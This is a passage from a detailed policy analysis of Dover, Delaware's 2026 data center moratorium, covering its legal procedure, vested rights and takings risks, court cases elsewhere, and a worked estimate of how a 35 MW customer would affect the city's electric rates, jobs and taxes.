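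Most of the other pauses are shorter than Dover's. Cleveland's was to last three months, through October 16, 2026. Charlotte chose 150 days and Savannah 155, both less than a third of Dover's term. The failed bill in the Delaware General Assembly would have imposed a statewide pause of about seven months. Urbana and Dubuque County chose a year, and so did Caroline County, Maryland, according to WBOC's *Caroline County approved one year moratorium on data centers*.

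A short pause keeps officials working and costs landowners less. It suits a city that has only zoning rules to write. Dover also has to set rates and buy power for the whole city, which Cleveland and Charlotte do not. But with a short pause, a city may run out of time and have to choose between extending it and adopting unfinished rules.

Prince George's County adopted a two-year pause, the longest in Maryland, to write a comprehensive law on zoning, siting and construction. Maine's pause would have run to November 1, 2027, about a year and a half after the legislature's vote. Dover's is therefore toward the long end of the range. Federalsburg, a small town in Caroline County, was considering a draft moratorium of up to ten years when WBOC reported on it in the summer. A town is unlikely to need ten years for a study, and a pause that long would effectively be a ban for anyone who wanted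 to build.

Dover's pause could reach a similar length through repeated extensions. Section 8 lets the council repeal the pause early, but it also lets the council extend it by ordinance after finding that "additional study remains necessary." It doesn't limit the length or number of extensions, and the city could justify one by its own delay in finishing the study. Cleveland allowed no more than three additional months. A similar cap in Dover, or a rule that the council must publish the unfinished study before voting to extend, would have given landowners and residents a firmer end date.

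## Adopting the pause lawfully: procedure, pending projects and lawsuits

Dover took 62 days to get from Hall's draft to a final vote. Some of the steps in between are only probable.

| Date in 2026 | Step | How certain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 11 | Committee of the Whole backs preparing an ordinance | Certain |
| September 14 | Committee's recommendation comes before the full council | On the agenda |
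| September 15 | Committee takes up Hall's proposed legislation | On the agenda |
| September 28 | First reading | Probable |
| October 12 | Public hearing | Probable |
| October 12 | Final vote | Certain |

In the September 14 item, the council was only asking staff to help write a moratorium ordinance. The city put it on the consent agenda, a list of routine items that the council passes in a single vote without discussion. The moratorium did not have its first reading that night, though a building code ordinance did.

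The first reading was probably on September 28, the council's only regular meeting between the September 15 committee meeting and the final vote. That date also fits Spotlight Delaware's August report that Hall planned to introduce the finished ordinance by September, and Hale's September 30 description of the council as "moving forward." The draft has blank lines for a first reading, a public hearing and a second reading, so Hall evidently expected a hearing. Dover's council usually holds one on the night of the final reading.

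It is unclear whether the Planning Commission reviewed the measure. Anderson told Delaware Public Media in August that the pause had to go through planning and zoning before it reached the council. When Dover changes its zoning code, the council normally gives the ordinance a first reading, refers it to the commission for a hearing, then holds its own hearing and votes. For example, one ordinance on the city's September 22, 2025 agenda was scheduled for a commission hearing on October 20 and a council hearing on November 10, seven weeks after the first reading.

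The moratorium can't have followed that route if its first reading was on September 28. The commission usually meets on the third Monday of the month, so its next regular meeting was October 19, a week after the council's final vote. It could have reviewed the proposal earlier, on August 17 or September 21, but each of those meetings came only six days after a committee discussion, which left little time to advertise a hearing. Unless the commission held a special meeting, it either reviewed the measure before the council formally introduced it or didn't review it.

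### Zoning change or ordinary ordinance?

The required procedure depends on what kind of law the moratorium is. Delaware cities get their zoning power from Title 22 of the state code. Under section 304, a zoning regulation can't take effect until the city has held a public hearing, and the city must publish the time and place in a newspaper at least 15 days ahead. Once a city has its original zoning in place, planning commission review depends mostly on the city's own rules.

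Section 304 does not cover an ordinance passed under the general police power, which is a government's power to protect health, safety and welfare. For such an ordinance, the council has to follow the city's charter and its own rules on readings, and the state's open meetings law requires it to post an agenda at least seven days ahead. Dover can finish the process in two weeks. One such ordinance on the city's July 27 agenda had its first reading on July 13.

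The moratorium seems to have moved on the two-week schedule, which could be a problem if it counts as zoning. The first reading was probably on September 28, only 14 days before October 12. To give 15 days' notice of an October 12 hearing, the city would have had to publish the notice by September 27. The city clerk may have done so, but a developer's lawyer would check the date on the newspaper notice first.

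Dover's safest course was to treat the moratorium as a zoning change and follow every step required for one, because a judge would probably care more about the measure's effects than its label. The city could argue that the moratorium isn't zoning, since it is temporary, moves no district boundary and partly concerns electric service. But the August draft makes that argument harder, because its opening finding relies on the council's power to enact "temporary land use regulations," and the ordinance would halt rezonings, conditional uses and site plans, which are routine zoning matters.

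Other governments have been more careful about procedure. Montgomery County, Maryland, passed a zoning amendment to define a data center and then a separate bill to impose its 18-month moratorium, according to MyMCMedia's *Montgomery County pauses new data centers for 18 months*. Milligan (2026) reported in *Garfield Township Tees Up Data Center Moratorium; Incomplete Application Submitted for Project* that Garfield Township, Michigan, decided to add a procedure for moratoriums to its zoning ordinance before considering a data center moratorium. In Delaware, the City of New Castle's *Planning Commission Public Hearing Mtg Agenda Packet* (2026) lists an August 31 commission hearing on the city's proposed data center standards, nearly eight weeks after their introduction. Those standards, though, are permanent rules and plainly zoning.

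There is also some doubt about whether a Delaware city may declare a moratorium, because the state's municipal zoning chapter doesn't mention one. Neighboring Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001) that a township's power to regulate land development did not include the power to suspend it. Delaware's courts don't have to follow that ruling, and Dover can rely on its own charter. The draft cites the state constitution, state law, the charter and the police power, but it doesn't name a section of any of them. A specific citation would have been worth adding before October.

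If a court found that Dover had skipped a required step, it could declare the moratorium void. The council could pass it again correctly, but a developer might file an application in the meantime.

Under Title 10, section 8126 of the Delaware Code, anyone challenging a zoning ordinance must sue within 60 days after the city publishes notice of its adoption. If Dover published that notice on October 13, the period ends on December 12, 2026. This deadline applies only to ordinances "relating to zoning," so the city can't easily rely on the deadline while denying that it had to follow the zoning procedure.

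The city's refusal to sign electric service agreements might survive even if a court struck down the zoning part of the pause, because it is a utility decision and the council controls the utility. A severability clause, which tells a court to keep the valid parts of a law if it strikes down others, would help. The City of Savannah's moratorium has one, but Dover's August draft does not. Courts sometimes separate the parts anyway. For a developer who needed 35 MW from the city, losing the service agreement would be nearly as big an obstacle as losing the building permit.

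### An emergency that took two months

The council took two months to act on the draft, even though it ends with an "Emergency Finding" that "immediate enactment is necessary" because several inquiries were pending and delay could harm existing customers.

That is inconsistent in one respect, because the council had had a full draft ordinance since August and did not need to spend its September 14 meeting approving a recommendation to prepare one. If officials expected an application within days, they took a considerable risk by waiting. No application is publicly known to have arrived, which suggests either that developers were less eager than the draft implied or that the public discussion had put them off.

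Two months was quick by Dover's standards, though. The change to the city's recreation rules is due to take five months from first committee discussion to final vote. The hydrogen zoning ordinance took nine weeks from first reading alone.

Some governments use a finding of emergency to skip notice and hearings, and others use one only to make an ordinance effective on the night it passes. Dover seems to have wanted only the immediate effective date, since the draft provides for two readings and a hearing. If so, the two months do little harm to the city's legal position, and the time for public comment probably helps it.

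Imperial County, California, shows the risk of relying more heavily on urgency. *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (Dodd, 2026) reports that a judge found the county had too little evidence of a present danger to the public, which California requires for an emergency moratorium. Dover's draft might not have met that standard either, because without figures for the city's reserves a judge could not tell how near the threat was. The California test does not apply in Delaware, and Dover would need to meet a similar one only if it had used the emergency to skip the ordinary steps.

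In Maryland, Montgomery County Executive Marc Elrich quickly imposed a six-month pause by executive order. The county council replaced the order the next month with the 18-month law, which The Banner said would likely be harder for developers to challenge.

### Which projects could claim the old rules?

Even if the city adopts the moratorium lawfully, a developer with a project already under way may have a vested right to finish it under the earlier rules. Delaware courts used to generally require that the developer have a building permit and have spent substantial money relying on it. The state Supreme Court adopted a more flexible test in *In re 244.5 Acres of Land* (2002). Courts now weigh the public interest behind the new rule against how far the developer relied in good faith on the old one.

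Under that test, the companies that called Dover's officials have almost no claim. Calling cost them nothing, and nobody at City Hall had promised them anything. Even a company that had bought land would have trouble, because buying a site isn't the same as relying on a particular zoning rule, and a careful buyer makes the purchase conditional on approval.

A complete application is a closer case. The applicant may have spent heavily on engineering, traffic and drainage plans drawn to the city's published standards. If the zoning already allowed the building and the plan met every requirement, the applicant had something definite to rely on. A project that needed a rezoning offered no such assurance, since the council was always free to refuse. Money spent before August 11 is much better evidence of good faith than money spent in September, when anyone following the news knew that a pause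 was coming. The city would respond by citing the strain on its electric system, and better figures on spare capacity would strengthen that argument too.

Developers sometimes file incomplete applications to get in before a moratorium takes effect. While Garfield Township was preparing its moratorium, an Illinois developer filed a site plan for a small data center in an existing industrial building. He left out the detailed engineering, lighting and landscaping plans, writing that he was applying only to establish the land use and obtain zoning approval. Milligan reported that the planning director refused to consider the application until it was complete. A Delaware court would probably not give such an application much weight, because the developer had done very little in reliance on the old rules.

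The owner of a half-built project has by far the best claim. An owner with a valid permit, a foundation and a steel frame would have met even the older, stricter test. The clause in the August draft that withholds certificates of occupancy is therefore very risky for the city. If the council kept it, the case for exempting any building already under construction would be overwhelming.

A vested right also determines which rules apply to a project. Because the draft's stay only delays city action, a developer who accepted an 18-month wait could still return in 2028 and argue for review under the 2026 zoning code.

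### When a delay becomes a taking

An owner without a vested right can still argue that the pause takes property without compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when government takes private property for public use, and courts apply this to some regulations that leave the owner in possession. Since *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), owners have been able to bring such claims against local governments directly in federal court.

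Courts decide most of these cases under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the Supreme Court let the city block an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. The Court considered the economic impact on the owner, how far the rule interfered with the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action. It did not set a formula for combining these factors.

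*Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) is the leading case on moratoriums. A regional agency had stopped nearly all building on environmentally sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan. Landowners argued that a complete ban on building was automatically a taking, however short. The Supreme Court disagreed, 6 to 3, and held that courts should judge such pauses under the *Penn Central* factors. It reasoned in part that if governments had to pay landowners for every delay, they would either stop planning or rush it.

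The decision helps Dover, but it doesn't protect every pause under 32 months. The landowners had relied on the automatic rule, so the Court did not weigh each owner's losses. It also suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism," and Dover's lasts 18 months.

Dover is in a strong position on economic impact. Owners around Lake Tahoe could build almost nothing, while an owner in a Dover industrial zone can still put up a warehouse or a small factory. If a site is worth $3 million to a data center developer and the owner's cost of money is 8 percent a year, waiting 18 months lowers its present value by about 11 percent, or $330,000. That is a real loss, but *Penn Central* cited earlier cases in which the Court had upheld rules that cut land values by 75 percent or more. The loss would be much larger if the developer dropped the project, though a court would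 then ask how much of the site's price had been speculative.

Expectations, like vested rights, depend on the project. Someone who bought land in September 2026 for a data center could hardly claim surprise. As for the character of the action, Dover is neither occupying anyone's land nor targeting one owner, and it has a planning purpose that courts recognize. That purpose becomes less convincing if the city does no planning. The city's best evidence for a skeptical judge would be a consultant's contract, a draft report and meeting minutes from 2027, and a lack of such records would greatly help the owner's case.

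The same applies even more strongly to an extension. Adding 14 months, as the August draft would allow, would extend Dover's pause to June 2029 and make it 32 months long, the same as Tahoe's. Garfield Township's proposed procedure allows one year and a single six-month extension, so officials there would have to justify the pause again before it could reach 18 months, the initial length of Dover's.

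The draft's exemption for takings and vested-right claims is a good idea but poorly worked out. It has no stated way for owners to request an exemption, no deadline for the city manager to recommend one, and no standard for the manager or council to apply beyond the legal doctrines themselves. Savannah's ordinance promises "objective standards and criteria for exceptions," and Little Rock's *An Ordinance to Establish a Temporary Eighteen-(18) Month Moratorium* would create an administrative relief procedure.

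A proper exemption procedure would protect the city as well as the owner. Federal courts generally want a final decision from the local government before they hear a takings claim, so an owner who had never asked for a clearly available exemption might have to apply for it first. Dover is in a weak position to make that argument because only the city manager can start the process. The clause also favors whoever can most credibly threaten to sue. If the council exempts one project and refuses a similar one, the second developer could claim unequal treatment.

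### What has happened in court

Developers have begun to make these arguments in court. They claim that officials exceeded their authority and violated due process and equal protection, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. In federal suits around the country, developers have also accused cities and counties of expressly targeting them, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*.

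The results so far are mixed, and several of the disputes never reached a ruling on whether a pause was constitutional.

In Tennessee, a federal judge dismissed a developer's challenge to a moratorium, partly because the developer was inconsistent about what kind of property interest it claimed, Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reported. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the developer may refile with a better complaint. A due process claim requires that the government have taken away something the developer already had, such as a permit or a right to one, and a hope of approval is not enough. The unnamed companies that approached Dover would have the same difficulty establishing a property interest.

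A Texas county rescinded its data center moratorium, apparently the first passed by a county in that state, after a developer sued for $100 million, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Texas County Rescinds Data Center Moratorium After $100M Lawsuit* (2026). The county's decision sets no precedent for other governments, and its legal position was weaker than a Delaware city's would be because Texas counties have no general zoning power. Still, Dover had a $7 million deficit this year, and a claim 14 times that size could frighten its council regardless of the claim's merits.

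In another Texas dispute, a judge dismissed a suit by developers seeking automatic approval of two proposed data centers in Hood County, leaving the county free to continue its review (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*). The case concerned the review of particular projects, so it supports a moratorium only indirectly.

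The county board in Logan County, Illinois, approved a 12-month moratorium in May 2026, but the state's attorney, who is the county's own lawyer, then declared it invalid. Olsen (2026), in *Data center moratorium declared invalid*, reported that this put the board on course to consider a $5 billion data center proposed by Hut 8, possibly as soon as August. No court had ruled on the moratorium. The board could have avoided the embarrassment by getting the legal opinion before the vote.

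Together with the Imperial County ruling, these cases suggest that a local government is most vulnerable to claims that it lacked authority or didn't follow the required procedure. Broader constitutional claims are harder to win. To defeat an equal protection claim, for instance, a city usually needs only a rational reason for treating data centers differently from other businesses, and their power use is an obvious one. The August draft was even easier to defend on this point because it stopped every new user above 5 MW. If the council limited the moratorium to data centers before October 12, it spared local manufacturers but made it easier for a data center developer to claim it was singled out.

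Nobody is publicly known to have sued Dover over its moratorium.

### Could Congress or the state override Dover?

A higher level of government could end the pause without a lawsuit over its merits. Congress can override local land-use rules when it regulates interstate commerce. In 2018 the Federal Communications Commission set a precedent in a related industry when it declared that local moratoriums on telecommunications facilities violated federal law.

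The federal government has not overridden local control over data center construction. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state and local regulation of AI models and systems, but the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1. The ban was aimed at rules for AI itself, so a city could have argued that it did not cover limits on buildings and electrical connections. An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025 speeds up federal permits for large data centers but does not change city zoning. In December 2025 he ordered his staff to draft a law overriding many state AI laws, but not state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

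States have more freedom to override city rules, since cities get their powers from them. In 2025, West Virginia's legislature exempted certain large data centers from county and city zoning. Dover has less reason to worry about Delaware's legislature, which added restrictions on data centers in its 2026 session. Delaware's constitution may also give the city some protection. If a bill forbidding cities to declare their own pauses cut back powers in municipal charters, it could need a two-thirds vote in each house, as the General Assembly's failed statewide moratorium did.

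## Studying the power system: what a 35-megawatt customer would do to Dover's bills

The electrical study that the August draft calls for needs engineers and a computer model of the wires, but Dover's budget and electric rates are enough to estimate roughly what a 35 MW customer, the size mentioned in the draft, would pay the city and cost the city to serve. At this year's rates and expected power prices, such a customer would slightly lower everyone else's bills. Fairly small changes in the power market or in the customer's contract would raise those bills instead.

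### A system that peaks at 164 MW

Dover's electric system covers 75 square miles and has about 25,000 customers, according to the City of Dover's *Electric Department*. Its largest customers include Dover Air Force Base, Kraft Heinz and Delaware State University. The city covers 24 square miles, according to the City of Dover's *2024 Annual Comprehensive Financial Report*, so about two-thirds of the electric territory lies outside the city limits.

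People in that outer area pay rates set by a council they cannot vote for. A data center on county land could get its building approvals from Levy Court and then ask Dover for electricity. The draft moratorium's title refers to facilities "within the City of Dover," so it is unclear whether the Electric Department would have to refuse.

Dover's highest demand in 2024 was 164 MW in summer and 113 MW in winter, according to Siemens Energy's *Grid Analysis Final Report* (2026), a study for Delaware's environmental department. A 35 MW customer would add 21 percent to the summer peak. That peak rose by 8 MW from 2020 to 2024, or 2 MW a year, so the customer would add about 17 years of growth at that rate all at once.

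Dover's summer and winter demand differ by more than the 35 MW the customer would use, so equipment that can carry 164 MW in July should have room for the customer in January, unless the shortage is on one particular line. If Dover is short of capacity, it is probably short on a limited number of hot afternoons.

Dover sells an estimated 728,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity a year. The estimate divides the $129,642 Dover collected for a green energy fund in fiscal year 2025 by the $0.000178 per kilowatt-hour that state law has municipal utilities collect. Sales at that level mean average use of about 83 MW, roughly half the peak, which is normal for a system with many homes.

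The city owns one power station, the 43 MW Van Sant plant. Its rated capacity is enough to supply the whole data center, but the city runs it very little. The City of Dover's *Annual Operating Budget Fiscal Year 2026-2027* sets aside $220,000 for generating fuel, which would pay for roughly 100 hours at full output if fuel costs $50 per MWh. The city already sells the plant's power and its availability into the regional market, and it would give up that income if it used the plant for the data center.

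Dover buys nearly all its electricity. Each year it prepares a wholesale power budget with The Energy Authority, a nonprofit that trades power for public utilities, according to the City of Dover's *Empowering Dover*. This year's budget expects $107.1 million in sales to customers and $77.1 million in power costs after income from generation, so most of a Dover electric bill pays for power bought elsewhere.

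That power has to reach Dover over lines the city does not control. Siemens Energy found that Delaware imports about 60 percent of its electricity, that wholesale prices are persistently higher in the south of the state than in the north, and that no major transmission project is far enough along to significantly change this. The study does not establish whether Dover's system could handle another 35 MW. The firm lacked the models, wiring diagrams and equipment ratings needed to simulate the state's local systems, so it relied on interviews, public data and industry benchmarks. Dover will have to simulate its own system, including each substation.

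### What the customer would pay, and what it would cost

If the data center's demand peaked at 35 MW every month and its average use were 85 percent of that peak (its load factor), it would use 35 × 8,760 hours × 0.85, or 260,610 MWh, a year. That is more than a third of the electricity Dover sells now.

The closest existing rate is for customers who take power at 69,000 volts and own the equipment that lowers the voltage. The City of Dover's *Rates & Tariffs* (2026) sets that rate at $11.38 a month per kilowatt of demand, plus 9.26 cents per kilowatt-hour. The data center would pay $4.8 million a year for demand and $24.1 million for energy.

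The city's first cost would be buying the energy. Its budget includes $41.9 million for fixed-price contracts, the Dover Sun Park solar farm and purchases from the PJM market, or about $57.50 for each MWh the city sells. The city would pay the market price at the time for new power, so the actual cost could easily differ from this figure by $10 per MWh.

The capacity charge is a separate payment that keeps enough power plants available for the hours of highest demand. PJM sets the price by auction. Siemens Energy noted that the last two auctions had reached the price cap. The December 2025 auction set a price of about $333 per megawatt-day for the year beginning June 2027. A data center that has to wait for Dover's moratorium to end would pay a later year's price, so $333 is only a placeholder.

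PJM also multiplies each utility's demand by a factor that allows for reserves. Dover's budget includes $21.3 million in capacity charges, which at this year's price of $329 works out to about 1.08 MW of capacity for each megawatt of its 2024 peak. The calculation below uses the same ratio, which is somewhat cautious because PJM's published factor is lower.

Transmission works similarly. The city expects to pay PJM $17 million this year for transmission and fees, or about $104,000 per megawatt of its peak demand. It also spends about $7 per MWh sold on renewable energy credits.

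The cost of new lines and substations is the hardest to estimate without knowing the site. The example assumes the city borrows $20 million for 20 years at 5 percent. The $20 million is more than four times this year's $4.6 million electric capital budget, but a site beside a strong substation might need much less.

| Item | Calculation | Millions of dollars a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | 260,610 MWh × $57.50 | 15.0 |
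| Capacity charge | 35 MW × 1.08 × $333 × 365 days | 4.6 |
| Transmission and fees | 35 MW × $104,000 | 3.6 |
| Renewable energy credits | 260,610 MWh × $6.94 | 1.8 |
| Lines and substations | Payments on a $20 million loan | 1.6 |
| **Total cost** | | **26.6** |
| **Customer's payments** | Demand and energy charges | **28.9** |
| **Left for other customers** | | **2.3** |

The $2.3 million would help pay for costs Dover already has, such as line crews, billing staff and debt. If the council passed all of it on to current customers in proportion to their use, they would save about 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. A home using 900 kilowatt-hours a month now pays about $161 and would save $2.80.

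The council might not pass it on. The city is due to transfer $11 million from the electric fund to its general fund this year, $1 million more than last year, and a council facing a deficit might prefer to raise that transfer. Residents would still benefit through city services or lower taxes, but electric customers outside the city limits would not.

The estimate may also overstate costs. Dover tends to budget far more for power than it spends. In fiscal year 2024, it budgeted $85.3 million for power supply and spent $46.3 million, the City of Dover reported. If energy cost $42 per MWh, as it did in fiscal year 2025, and rates did not change, the data center would leave $6.3 million a year for other customers.

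### When other customers' bills would rise

A $10 rise in the price of energy would cost the city another $2.6 million a year and turn the $2.3 million gain into a small loss. A higher capacity price could also produce a loss. PJM calculated that its December 2025 auction would have cleared at about $530 per megawatt-day without the cap. At that price, the data center would cost other customers about $400,000 a year.

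Dover's rates already include a clause for spreading such increases. If the city pays more for fuel, purchased power or transmission than its base rates assume, it can add a charge to every kilowatt-hour it sells. The charge is currently zero, but if the city had to buy expensive power for a data center, the clause would spread the expense among all customers, including those whose use had not changed.

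The data center's load factor, its average demand as a share of its peak, matters just as much. Capacity and transmission together cost the city about $235,000 a year per megawatt, while the demand charge brings in only $137,000. The city makes up the difference from its margin on energy. That margin is enough if the customer uses power almost constantly, but a data center that peaked at 35 MW and averaged less than about 59 percent of that would cost the city more than it paid. A company that fills its building slowly, or rents it to tenants who leave, could stay below that level for years.

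Dover could also easily lose money by offering a discount. The 69,000-volt rate is available only by special contract, and developers are used to bargaining. Taking one cent per kilowatt-hour off the energy price would cost the city $2.6 million a year, more than the whole gain.

The rate is also meant for places where Dover's existing facilities are adequate. A data center that needs $20 million of new lines doesn't fit that description. This helps the city, because the developer can't simply demand the published price.

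### If the customer leaves after five years

If the data center closed after five years, the city would still owe $16.7 million on its 20-year loan. If the city had also bought the next two years of power for the customer at $57.50 and had to resell it at $45, it would lose another $6.5 million, for a total of $23.2 million.

The current rate provides some protection by setting a minimum monthly bill, which is the demand charge multiplied by 75 percent of the customer's highest demand in the current month and the ten before it. If the special contract kept its account open, the data center would owe about $300,000 a month for ten more months, or $3 million altogether. That would leave the city with $20.2 million to recover.

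Over the five years, the data center would have contributed $11.4 million. If the city had saved that money, its net loss would be $8.8 million. If it had used the money to reduce bills, as residents would probably expect, the remaining customers would have to cover the full $20.2 million. Spread over five years, this would cost the 900-kilowatt-hour home about $5 a month, after five years of saving $2.80 a month.

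Dover has money to soften such a loss. The budget lists $10.5 million in a rate-stabilization reserve and projects $51.4 million in working capital at the end of the fiscal year. Some of the new equipment might also serve a later customer, since a substation in an industrial park can usually be used again before long. But ratepayers funded those reserves, so they would still bear the loss if the city spent the money on a stranded cost.

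Capacity and transmission charges would temporarily increase the loss. PJM bases them on past peak demand, so the city could keep paying for the customer's share after the customer had left. This could add several million dollars, depending on the month the customer left.

### Contract terms that change the result

The most useful protection would be to make the developer pay for its own lines and substations before construction. Paying the $20 million in advance would raise the yearly gain from $2.3 million to $3.9 million and reduce the loss when the developer left from $20.2 million to $3.5 million. The draft in the City of Dover's *Council Committee of the Whole Meeting Agenda* (2026) is meant to have future applicants bear an "equitable share" of the costs their projects cause. For equipment that only the applicant needs, that share should be the full cost.

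Power supply needs separate treatment because it makes up most of the cost. Dover could buy the data center's electricity under dedicated contracts and charge the data center the actual price plus a fixed margin. If market prices rose, the data center would then pay the increase on its own electricity directly, and that increase would not enter the clause that spreads costs among all customers. The data center would take on more price risk, but a large technology company can manage that risk better than a household can.

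Minimum payments help if the customer uses less power than it promised. In July 2025, Ohio regulators approved a strong version for AEP Ohio, an investor-owned utility. New data centers above 25 MW must pay for at least 85 percent of the power they sign up for, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years, including a four-year start-up period. They must also show that they can meet their obligations and pay a fee if they cancel. AEP Ohio later reported that requests for service had fallen from about 30,000 MW to 13,000 MW. Some developers may have found the terms too expensive, but the size of the drop suggests that many requests had been speculative. Dover could get a better idea of which of its own inquiries are serious by charging for them.

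An exit fee would make a departing customer repay what the city still owed on the loan it took out to serve that customer. In the example, the fee would start near $20 million and fall as the city repaid the loan. The city could collect little of it from a company whose only asset was an empty building. Dover would therefore need a cash deposit, a bank's letter of credit or a guarantee from the parent company, and would have to keep that security large enough to cover the fee as it changed.

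Dover's rate for federal customers at 69,000 volts already requires them to submit a three-year forecast of their demand every January and report any change of more than 1 MW within 30 days. The ordinary 69,000-volt rate has no such rule. Adding the same rule there would cost almost nothing and would make the city less likely to buy power for servers that are never installed.

Cutting use at peak hours could help more than anything except advance payment. PJM bases capacity charges on use during the few hours each summer when regional demand is highest. A data center that shut down or ran on its own generators in those hours could avoid most of the charge. It would also reduce the load on Dover's lines on the afternoons when they carry the most power.

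Dover's interruptible rate is $7.89 per kilowatt and 7.18 cents per kilowatt-hour. The 35 MW data center would pay $22 million a year, $6.9 million less than on the ordinary rate. If it shut off at every important peak and the city avoided all the capacity and transmission charges, the city would still gain $3.6 million. If it ran through those peaks, the city would lose $4.6 million.

The rate schedule leaves the penalty for running at the peak "to be determined by City Manager." That might not matter for a small factory, but a 35 MW customer's contract should specify a penalty of at least $4.6 million, the amount that running at the peak would cost. The operator also has to be able to cut its use, which is easier for a company training AI models than for one running a hospital's records.

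On-site generation raises a similar problem. A data center with its own plant will usually want the city's lines as a backup. If its generator broke down on the hottest day of the year, the city would need 35 MW when demand was already high. Dover's standby rate charges $4.93 per kilowatt to reserve backup service, or $2.1 million a year for 35 MW if the city bills it monthly. That would cover only about a quarter of the yearly capacity and transmission costs if the breakdown coincided with the peaks that set those costs.

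The city also has to know when customers are using power. Officials removed a $7 million upgrade to advanced meters while preparing this year's budget. Large customers already have meters that record demand, so Dover could still bill a data center correctly. But Siemens Energy recommended better metering and better monitoring of local circuits as early investments for utilities like Dover's. Without them, the power study will depend more on estimates.

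### What research has found about prices

The worked example depends on two effects that researchers have measured separately. A new customer helps pay for existing equipment, and it competes with everyone else for scarce power.

In 2025, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found evidence of the first effect. They used a regression, a statistical method for separating several influences, to estimate how growth in demand affected changes in states' electricity prices from 2019 to 2024. A 10 percent increase in a state's demand was associated with an average price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower than it would otherwise have been, probably because utilities spread the fixed cost of their wires over more sales.

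Applying that number to Dover would be unwise. The 35 MW data center would raise sales by 36 percent, so the regression would predict a drop of about 2 cents, compared with 0.3 cents in the worked example. Large users may also choose states where power is already getting cheaper. The average price can also fall without lowering anyone's bill. Dover's average is now about 14.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the data center would pay about 11.1 cents, so adding it would pull the average down to 13.8 cents even if every household's bill stayed the same.

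A 2025 study by the consulting firm E3, which Amazon commissioned, compared what individual data centers paid their utilities with what it cost to serve them. It estimated that a typical 100 MW Amazon facility left a surplus of about $3.4 million a year for other customers. That is $34,000 per megawatt, about half the gain in the Dover example. Amazon had an interest in the result, but the estimate is believable for a steady customer on a well-designed rate. It is weaker evidence for a smaller company that might leave.

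The evidence for the second effect comes from Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets. It recalculated PJM's capacity auctions without data centers' existing and expected demand, leaving everything else the same. In its recalculation, the auctions cost $9.3 billion less for the year beginning June 2025, $7.3 billion less for the next year and $6.5 billion less for the one after. The total difference was $23.1 billion, nearly half of what the three auctions actually cost.

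That method shows how much data centers added to the cost of the auctions as they were held. It probably overstates the lasting effect, since high prices should eventually bring new power plants, and some of the data centers in the forecasts may never open. But the price cap held down the cost of the last two auctions, so their prices did not fully reflect the shortage.

In fiscal year 2025, Dover received slightly more in capacity credits than it paid in capacity charges. This year it expects charges of $21.3 million and credits of $10.6 million, a net cost of $10.7 million. This year's figures come from a cautious budget, while those for 2025 are actual results, but most of the rise is plausible given the jump in PJM's prices.

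If data centers caused the same share of Dover's net capacity cost as of the regional total, they caused about $4.8 million of it. That is about $6 a month for the 900-kilowatt-hour home, twice what the hypothetical data center would save it. Dover pays this despite having no large data center, because hundreds of them together affect the PJM market. One 35 MW building would hardly affect a market that size.

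Delmarva Power's rates have also risen sharply. The Delaware Division of the Public Advocate calculated that the utility's summer supply rate for homes rose 114 percent between 2021 and 2026. Fuel prices and other pressures contributed, so data centers aren't responsible for the whole increase. Delmarva's transmission rate rose 93.5 percent between 2020 and 2025.

The findings are compatible because they cover different costs and mostly different years. The Berkeley and Brattle researchers studied a period that ended before PJM's capacity price jumped in June 2025. Many utilities then had spare equipment and could buy capacity cheaply, so a new customer mainly added revenue. Since then, PJM has been short of power plants, and a new customer raises the price for all existing customers. A utility's own wires may still have room, so one data center can help local ratepayers even as the industry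 as a whole raises their bills.

Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, shows both effects. Its legislature's audit commission concluded in December 2024 that data centers were then paying the full cost of their service. It also projected that, if demand grew without limits, new power plants and transmission could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, not counting inflation.

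The older evidence gives Dover reason to expect some benefit if a substation has spare capacity. The newer evidence matters more for a customer arriving in 2028 or later, because the city would have to buy that customer's power in a tight market.

### Jobs and taxes per megawatt

Hall's other concern was that data centers would use up power that could go to businesses with more workers. She is clearly right that data centers employ fewer people per megawatt than other businesses. The Virginia commission found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors. If that building used as much power per square foot as the campus proposed for Delaware City, it would draw 50 MW, or one megawatt per job.

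American industry uses about 1 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 114,000 MW. Manufacturers employ nearly 13 million people, or about 110 per megawatt even if they use all of that electricity. An aluminum smelter would employ far fewer people per megawatt, and a clothing factory far more.

Logistics provides even more jobs per megawatt. A 500,000-square-foot warehouse that uses 7 kilowatt-hours per square foot a year draws an average of 0.4 MW, so with 200 workers it would have 500 jobs per megawatt. Refrigeration or a fleet of electric trucks would lower that ratio considerably.

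Property tax per megawatt gives a similar ranking. Dover lists a current tax rate of 45.5 cents per $100 of value, before any increase for this year. The table applies that rate to three illustrative projects. The data center's range is wide because assessors might count only the land and shell, at perhaps $2 million per megawatt, or also the built-in power and cooling equipment, at perhaps $10 million.

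| Project | Power | Permanent jobs per MW | City property tax per MW each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data center worth $70 million to $350 million | 35 MW | 1 | $9,100 to $45,500 |
| Factory worth $30 million | 2 MW | 100 | $68,000 |
| Warehouse worth $50 million | 0.4 MW | 500 | $570,000 |

The data center looks better in total dollars. It would pay $320,000 to $1.6 million a year in property tax, compared with $137,000 from the factory and $228,000 from the warehouse. That tax and the $2.3 million left over from its electric bill would help a city with a $7 million deficit. The data center would also bring construction work, most of which would end within a year or two. In Virginia, a large site has as many as 1,500 workers at the busiest stage of construction.

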